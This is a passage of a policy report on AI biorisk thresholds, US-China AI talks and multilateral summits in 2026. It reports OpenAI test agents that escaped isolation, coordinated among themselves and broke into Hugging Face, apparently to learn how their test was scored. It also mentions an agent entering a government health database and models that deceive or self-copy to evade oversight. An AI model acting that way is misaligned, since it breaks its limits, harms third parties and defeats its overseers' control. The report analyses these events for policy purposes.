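Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might meet the old threshold but judged that they didn't meet the new one.

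The new wording is defensible because almost any good research assistant significantly helps a scientist, so the old threshold might have covered many ordinary tools. But a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold just as its models approach it, and outsiders can't easily check the decision. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company's mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so.

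The decision also had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 extra biology safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. It was hard to block only the harmful questions because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

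### What the tests of Mythos found

Anthropic relies heavily on experts' judgement to apply the higher threshold. For Mythos 5.1, specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had fewer safeguards, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

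The experts considered most of their scenarios feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, graders rated their plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. Some of the model's figures were guesses, and it gave reassuring answers about practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. People who knew the subject caught more of these errors. Similarly, novices in the laboratory trial struggled to recognise wrong answers. This is further evidence that AI currently does more to help people who already have expertise than to replace that expertise.

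Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem, and graders thought that matching their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

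In the biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Such statements are weak evidence, since novices' opinions of how useful AI was in the laboratory trial differed depending on whether they had it. The graders' estimates are somewhat better evidence, but they are also opinions about something nobody tried.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. The public can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic's safety case therefore depends partly on how well it checks those organisations.

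### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's "High" level, which is close to Anthropic's lower threshold, covers models that could give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025 that the company would treat that product as High and switch on the matching safeguards. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It made the same decision about GPT-5 the following month. Its top level, "Critical", covers models that could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the work without people.

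Google DeepMind has been slower to declare that a model has crossed its threshold, which is significant help for attackers with low or moderate resources. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and sometimes usable information, but generally not in enough detail to reach that threshold. These OpenAI and Google decisions are about a year old or more, so they are a poor guide to what either company thinks of its newest models.

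Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assessed models of broadly similar ability but reached different conclusions, partly because they handle uncertainty differently. Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards when they couldn't rule out that their models would give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, whereas Google based its published conclusion on what its model had failed to do.

### Could the tests miss a sudden change?

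Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the higher threshold, but doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden jump in advance. Each model does slightly better than the last, and the company decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. It hasn't said what score would have led it to a different conclusion. If someone found a way round the models' poor judgement, for example by combining several tools, the danger could increase sharply without a new model or a new round of tests.

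*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion and criticises the evidence for it. The expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that one automated test gave people two to ten times the resources it gave the model, so the model's score may have been too low. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not reported any outside check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had shared the model with outsiders for other risks.

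More experts and independent checks would make the judgements more reliable, but would not settle what to do about a model that falls just short of a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which practical bottlenecks a model has reduced. A company might then have to act when a model began to give reliable help with one difficult stage, even if the attacker would still fail at the next. Anthropic has already done something like this informally by tightening safeguards on models that it placed below CB-2. Written warning levels would let outsiders see in advance what evidence should trigger tighter safeguards.

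## Why did US-China talks start with non-state actors, and what displaced them?

American officials put non-state actors first on their agenda for AI talks with China in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. China agreed to talk about AI but never publicly accepted that agenda. By November the two governments were mostly discussing how to warn each other of AI incidents and keep humans in control. The official accounts of the talks do not mention biological weapons.

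Much of what the public knows about the talks comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the table separates what both governments confirmed from what only one of them said.

| Date | Both governments confirmed | Only one side said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | An official meeting on AI in Geneva | US: concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to American technology restrictions |
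| May 2026 | A future government dialogue on AI | US: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | US: interest in monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks |
| November 2026 | That their leaders discussed AI | US: "joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions. China: AI always under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

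The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, focused on military uses of AI, not on non-state actors, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. So the talks did cover misuse, but the Americans were worried about misuse by the Chinese state.

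Zheng Lefeng blames the lack of results on different views of the threat, different approaches to policy and the change of government in Washington. The two countries did agree on one point in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country's policy depended on the other's, and that the two sides had negotiated only when and how to announce it.

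Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, but they didn't agree to restart official talks until May 2026.

### Bessent's protocol

Before the Beijing summit, Trump's advisers said they wanted a formal channel on AI to avoid accidental conflict, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. Non-state actors were not the first reason American officials gave for talks. A Chinese spokesperson would not confirm that AI was on the agenda.

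On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder, reporting for Reuters, links the talks to officials' fears that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. The Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks patch their software, so Bessent, as its head, was probably thinking of cyberattacks before biological ones.

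Bessent didn't present the two countries as equals in designing the protocol. He doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world".

China confirmed much less. When a reporter asked about AI regulation on 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had "constructive exchanges" and agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Guo talked about development, governance and the common welfare, and didn't mention a protocol, non-state actors, hacking or biology. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, was equally general.

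The American written record has even less on AI. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and Boeing aircraft but doesn't mention AI. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) lists the outcomes that each government announced by 17 May, and AI is on neither list. The non-state protocol was therefore only an American proposal, which China neither accepted nor rejected in public.

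The protocol could also have been obsolete before anyone drafted it. Restricting access to Mythos would help only until an open-weight model matched it. By AISI's estimate of the lag, that could have happened as early as August, and the two governments didn't hold their first official exchange until September.

A serious attempt to keep strong models from criminals would have burdened China more than the United States, because it would have meant asking Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nearly all Chinese models are open. They advise against using the talks to press China on this, partly because Washington encourages open models at home.

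### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

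Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company had first tried to defend itself against the attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The break-in showed Washington that a leading American company could lose track of its own agents. Beijing could use the defence as an argument for open models.

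A protocol aimed at terrorists and criminals would not have covered this incident. An agreement to report serious accidents would have.

### From cyberattacks to incidents

Plans for a September meeting were under way that month. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the subject as the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions caused by competition. That subject was already broader than Bessent's protocol.

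In early September, an anonymous source told Reuters that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), which carried the story, adds that Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

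The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" could cover attacks by a ransomware gang's agents or by a company's own agents acting without permission. Asking companies to police themselves could help with both, but it is a more obvious response to the Hugging Face break-in than to crime, because only OpenAI could have contained its test agents. A criminal can switch to another company's model or download one.

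Bessent made the agenda even vaguer on 16 September. He told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and ways to stop the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart, and that he expected to cover both open and closed models. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) doesn't mention non-state actors. China's foreign ministry had just warned against "fear-mongering" and criticised American AI companies' calls to slow down.

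Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend and announced on Sunday 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He presented it as a way to make the two leading AI powers more transparent to each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue.

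Economic officials led the talks, and AI shared the agenda with trade and rare earths. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended an exchange between specialists instead. The talks probably favoured simple proposals, because negotiators who also have to settle tariffs have little time for the details of model testing.

This time China agreed to something specific. Xinhua's official list from the Washington summit, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the American counterpart, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces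 the same channel and uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) confirms the November timetable from the American side.

The channel is therefore the clearest result of the talks so far. Neither side's announcement defines what counts as an incident, who must report it or how quickly. A break-in by runaway agents would presumably qualify, and so might a terrorist's use of an American model to attack a Chinese power station. Non-state misuse could return to the agenda through the channel, but only after an attack or an attempted one, whereas Bessent's protocol was meant to prevent attacks.

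### Human control and the Shenzhen meeting

The two presidents described the September talks very differently. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", said this was China's position too, and called the Justice Department America's guardrail. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in July at the World AI Conference.

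Bessent moved closer to Xi's language in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises three aims for the dialogue:

- exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release
- keep human judgement in command of the technology
- set up a direct channel so that each country can warn the other about serious incidents involving its models

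The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise highlights the testing methods and the alert channel. Neither account of this speech mentions non-state actors, although six months earlier Bessent had described the whole project as a defence against them. Testing before release could still reduce misuse, since a developer that finds dangerous abilities can add safeguards, but it would also catch models that behave badly without any criminal involved.

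Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account repeated the phrase about human control. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

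His wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second version would allow an autonomous drone to act alone in a small operation. So far, the agreement is known only from one side's account of a conversation. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

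In May, Bessent had described non-state misuse as a reason to cooperate with China, but in the interview he used a form of it as a reason to stay ahead. He said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead.

### Is biology on the agenda?

None of the official accounts examined here mentions biology: Guo's answer, the White House's May fact sheet, Xinhua's September list and the reported contents of Bessent's November speech. Press reports of the White House's September fact sheet don't mention it either.

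Officials may still have discussed biological weapons. Governments leave sensitive subjects out of public statements, and both "shared risks" and "best practices for testing" could include them. American testers at CAISI already cover biology, so a real exchange on testing methods would probably touch on it. But reports of what Washington wanted to discuss mentioned cyberattacks and not biology.

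Outside experts had suggested misuse by non-state actors as a subject for the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of subjects includes AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, along with hacking and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They also cite Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who thought the two governments might agree on red lines for biosecurity and for non-state use, but they considered such an agreement too ambitious for the first stage.

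### What the unofficial talks proposed

Experts outside government had worked on non-state misuse before the US and Chinese governments took it up. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II (unofficial) dialogue between experts from the two countries on AI and national security. In a collection of essays by participants, Chan makes three proposals.

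The United States and China could agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on the information models provide about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. If models in both countries refused the same requests, attackers would gain less from switching to a model with weaker safeguards. The proposal works best for models that companies run on their own servers.

Chan also suggests sharing information about people who try to misuse AI, such as example prompts, patterns of behaviour, apparent aims and possible identities. A group that asked an American model about one step of an attack and a Chinese model about the next might look harmless to each company. The two countries have shared information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though, as Chan admits, only to a limited degree.

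The last proposal is a hotline for crises that may involve non-state actors. Officials could use it to establish who was behind a disguised attack before anyone retaliated. This proposal is the closest to the channel the governments adopted in September, though that channel is for "AI incidents" of any kind and Chan's hotline was meant for non-state attacks.

Other contributors to the collection mostly support these ideas but doubt they are enough. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings warns that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require large, distinctive sites, and that states have failed to agree on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He still sees promise in screening people who seek advanced DNA synthesis tools. Qi Haotian wants the two governments to start with small, separate steps, such as adopting similar safeguards in parallel. Officials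 could then build trust through practice without first agreeing on political values.

In early September, Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, made the fullest Chinese case for starting with misuse. Xiao calls this approach "perhaps most promising" because both countries share an interest in preventing misuse, and describes cyber and biological misuse as "logical starting points". Experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical issues, so the main obstacles are political. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting and giving scientists safe places to disagree.

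Xiao's detailed suggestions include steps to reduce AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, a list of facilities that should be off limits, and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. None deals specifically with biology, and lists of forbidden targets would restrain governments more than criminals, since a ransomware gang has no reason to respect them. Xiao adds that the governments may find it easiest to show goodwill on broader social risks, such as harm to children and lost jobs. Misuse may therefore be the most valuable early subject but not the easiest.

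Xiao notes that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda of its own, so Washington's wording shaped much of the international discussion. The apparent shift from non-state actors to incidents may therefore partly reflect a change in how one American official described the talks.

### Four explanations, tested against the dates

Perceived danger doesn't fully explain which threats the talks covered. In September 2026, Anthropic published its cases of worrying biological research, and in November, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Yet non-state misuse faded from the American description of the talks in the same months. Officials may have decided after July that runaway agents were the bigger danger, which would fit the new focus on incidents. But that wouldn't explain why biology never appeared, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been applying extra biological safeguards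 since 2025.

Shared interest explains why American officials thought China might accept their proposal, but not why the talks started with non-state actors or why that subject was later displaced. Neither government wants criminals to attack its banks or terrorists to start an epidemic, and the World AI Conference statement in July had put the subject on China's diplomatic agenda. The two governments also had this interest in 2024, when they talked about something else, and they still had it in November.

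The September list also shows that a shared interest in stopping criminals can lead to public cooperation, since it records joint drug investigations and the arrest of dozens of suspects in the two countries. AI-assisted crime could have had a similar entry, but drug investigators have suspects to arrest and chemicals to seize, while the worst AI-assisted attacks have not happened.

Recent events fit the timing of the American proposals better. Bessent announced the protocol 37 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, while his department was helping banks prepare for the model. He proposed the notification mechanism about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each proposal suited the event it followed, since the protocol was meant to keep dangerous models away from attackers and the notification mechanism was meant to get accidents reported quickly.

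The break-in probably didn't create the idea of an incident channel, though. Trump's advisers had wanted one before the May summit, and Chan had suggested a hotline before the governments revived their talks. In Sedensky's account, Bessent didn't mention the break-in when he announced the proposal. The break-in most likely made the idea more urgent and easier to defend. It also can't explain much about China, which was already talking about human control and kept doing so.

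**Ease of agreement** best explains what China was willing to confirm. An incident channel needs contact points and a willingness to use them. Neither government has to show the other its models, restrict its companies or define which models are dangerous, and each can decide for itself what to report. A general promise of human control is even easier to make, and Biden and Xi had already made a narrower one in Lima. The protocol on non-state actors, by contrast, would have raised the hard question of open-weight models almost at once.

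This explanation doesn't easily account for the subjects that nobody took up. Child safety might have been the easiest subject, but it isn't in the reported outcomes. A joint statement against using AI to make biological weapons also looks easy, since both countries have already renounced such weapons by treaty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a ban on this use of AI to the UN Security Council the day before the September summit began in earnest. Biology may be awkward for these two governments in particular, because the White House's website has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19" and Beijing rejects that account of the pandemic. This dispute may have kept biology off the agenda, but that is a guess.

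The dates suggest that recent events shaped what Washington proposed and ease of agreement shaped what Beijing accepted. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since it rests on only two American proposals and two triggering events. If officials were simply following events, a serious attempt at a biological attack could put biology on the agenda within weeks, but laboratory evidence might not do so beforehand, however much there was.

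### Do the talks help China?

American critics of the talks distrust China more than they dispute the risks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, expects China to keep hacking American infrastructure whatever its leaders say at summits. Trump objects instead that slowing American AI development would help China catch up.

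Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to one but wanted details, so criticism of the talks doesn't strictly follow party lines. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious. They said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

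MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks need not involve concessions. Each country would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons. The talks would not cover export controls or Chinese access to American models. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter chip controls but still thinks cooperation on AI safety is possible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need to talk regularly before an emergency, since officials who have never spoken to each other would find it hard to judge whether a warning is honest.

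So far, there is little evidence that the talks have distracted Washington from rivalry. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Xiao had advised against this kind of timing. The presidents still met and discussed AI, which supports the view that talks and rivalry can coexist, but the timing of the restrictions may also help explain why the meeting produced nothing more detailed.

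The worry about giving away secrets depends on what the two sides exchange. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals little about how to build one, but testing methods are more sensitive. The American framework for testing models' hacking ability is secret even from the American public, so officials probably couldn't share much of it with China.

Information about attackers would be the most sensitive to share, but it would also help most against non-state misuse. Anthropic has attributed one of the best-known AI-assisted hacking campaigns to a Chinese state-sponsored group. If American officials shared details of a suspected criminal who turned out to work for Chinese intelligence, they would reveal to Chinese intelligence how they had caught one of its hackers. Chinese officials would have the same fear about exposing American hackers. Limiting the exchange to clear criminal cases, such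 as fraud gangs that steal from people in both countries, would reduce that risk.

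## Which threats do multilateral talks put first?

The threats that multilateral talks put first have changed over time. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. In 2024, a similar group concentrated on AI that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. The next two summits named none of these threats. By late 2026, most of the discussion was about keeping AI under human control, though a ban on AI-made biological weapons still looked like one of the easier things to agree on.

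### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants, including the United States and China, said they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about its power to amplify disinformation. They warned that deliberate misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm.

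The declaration's wording is vague. It refers to biotechnology, which is an industry, and doesn't mention weapons, terrorists or criminals. A government could sign it while worrying mainly about hostile states or laboratory accidents, which probably made it easier to get both the United States and China to sign.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more precise. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The only other kind of severe risk they described was a model evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

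They didn't list cyberattacks as a severe risk. The closest they came was to suggest checking how well a model withstands malicious attacks, which concerns attacks on the AI system itself.

This isn't quite a ranking, because the ministers never said these were the only severe risks. But they planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Help with chemical and biological weapons was therefore a leading candidate for an internationally agreed limit, although China did not sign the statement.

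### Paris and New Delhi

Governments did not agree on those thresholds in Paris. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in the version EU governments received three days before the summit, covers access to AI, open models, jobs, energy and avoiding market concentration. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul meetings for their work on safety, but the only specific risk it commits to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". It doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or non-state actors.

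The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), applies only to civil uses of AI. This limit can't explain the omission. Earlier summits had the same limit, according to the note that sets it, but the Seoul ministers still discussed weapons.

According to ANI, an Indian news agency, 58 countries, including China, signed the text, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text didn't deal adequately with national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation.

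India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and affordable access to computing. Its only statement on danger is that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". It favours voluntary measures led by industry, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

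| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Cyber threats | Biological threats | Non-state actors | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Named | Named, as "biotechnology" | Not named | Named |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Not named as a severe risk | Named, as weapons | Named | Named |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US or Britain | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
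| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries and two international bodies, including the US, China and Britain | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The most specific text had the fewest signatories and the vaguest had the most, as one would expect if every signatory can object to a sentence. But the size of the group doesn't fully explain how specific a text is, since the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration and it still named two dangerous fields.

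The hosts also shaped the agenda. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit. France shared the chair of its summit with India and wanted to promote European AI companies, including Mistral, which publishes open-weight models. Most of the countries that met in New Delhi have no frontier developer of their own, so their main worry is often that they won't have enough access to AI.

Those countries still have reasons to fear misuse. In Chan's collection, Qi Haotian points out that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime because their regulators and police have fewer resources, and that even a small malicious group could cause disproportionate disruption there. The New Delhi text therefore shows what 87 governments could accept in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, but it is poor evidence that they considered the threats small.

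### The G7 and the G20

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, named both threats before any of the summits did. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley meeting, it published a code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima AI Process. Among the risks the code asks companies to look for, it lists CBRN risks first, including lower barriers for non-state actors, and offensive cyber capabilities second. The EU later took a similar approach in its code of practice. The G7 code is voluntary, and China isn't a G7 member.

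By 2025, G7 leaders had shifted their focus away from these threats. Their AI statement from Kananaskis, Canada, was mainly about getting businesses to adopt AI and supplying the energy it needs.

In 2026 the United States chaired the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, and announced three themes for the year: cutting regulation, securing affordable energy and pioneering new technology. AI fits the third as an opportunity, and none of the three is about misuse. The leaders' summit was due to take place in Miami in mid-December.

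American officials also promoted this view at a Washington summit in June, where Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed his order on testing models for hacking ability. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between restricting a dangerous model at home and opposing shared restrictions abroad.

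### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the United Nations General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France, as that month's president of the Security Council, held the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

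The Council had already debated AI in 2025. According to a United Nations record, Secretary-General António Guterres warned in that debate that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt critical infrastructure within minutes, and he called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

France had to show that frontier AI belonged in a body responsible for international peace and security. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Misuse was therefore the formal reason for the meeting, but the speakers spent at least as much time on loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the four invited experts wanted:

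- Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the major threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI stressed human control, and proposed common standards for measuring models' abilities. He also wanted secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share newly discovered vulnerabilities.
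- Dario Amodei of Anthropic named two risks, misuse and loss of control. His main example of misuse was biological weapons.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face feared an "asymmetry" of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

Bengio went further than the others on regulation. He called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

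Nobody in these summaries put ordinary cybercrime first, although it is the kind of misuse with the most evidence. The cyberattack they had in mind was the one OpenAI's own agents carried out on Hugging Face. Altman's channels for sharing vulnerabilities would also help against criminals.

### The UN scientific panel

Bengio was also speaking as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to give governments a shared account of the evidence. As the Assembly opened, the panel published a brief on AI agents and the risk that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief describes the Hugging Face break-in in detail.

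The panel's evidence on loss of control therefore included a recent incident with a known victim. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Nobody could offer the Council a comparable case of a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He was warning about advanced AI in general. His statement doesn't show that the panel has estimated the chance of a biological attack or compared it with the cyber threat.

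### Amodei's sequence and Pakistan's objection

Amodei proposed three kinds of agreement between governments, beginning with narrow ones that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would also need ways to test what a frontier model can do and to verify one another's commitments. Finally, he wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

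This order is based on what governments could accept. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei considered both misuse and loss of control serious enough for the Council, and that he didn't claim biological weapons were more urgent than loss of control. The ban would require little change from Anthropic, which already blocks such requests. The later steps would require more of AI companies, and Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply.

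Pakistan, an elected member of the Council, was worried about who would lose access to the technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called for human control over AI and highlighted misinformation and cyberattacks. He also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

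The objection has some merit. When Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, a bank in Karachi that wasn't among them would have faced the same future attackers as those organisations, but without the best tool for finding its own weaknesses. Developing countries have made a similar complaint about biology for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some members say Western export controls break that promise.

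But Dar's warning applies to Amodei's later steps, in which somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to share. It is hardly an argument against a ban on AI-made biological weapons, because the ban would deny Pakistan nothing it is entitled to have. A government could support the ban and still fear that it would lead to those decisions about models.

### What the United States rejects

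The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the message to the Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he wanted countries to make their own rules instead.

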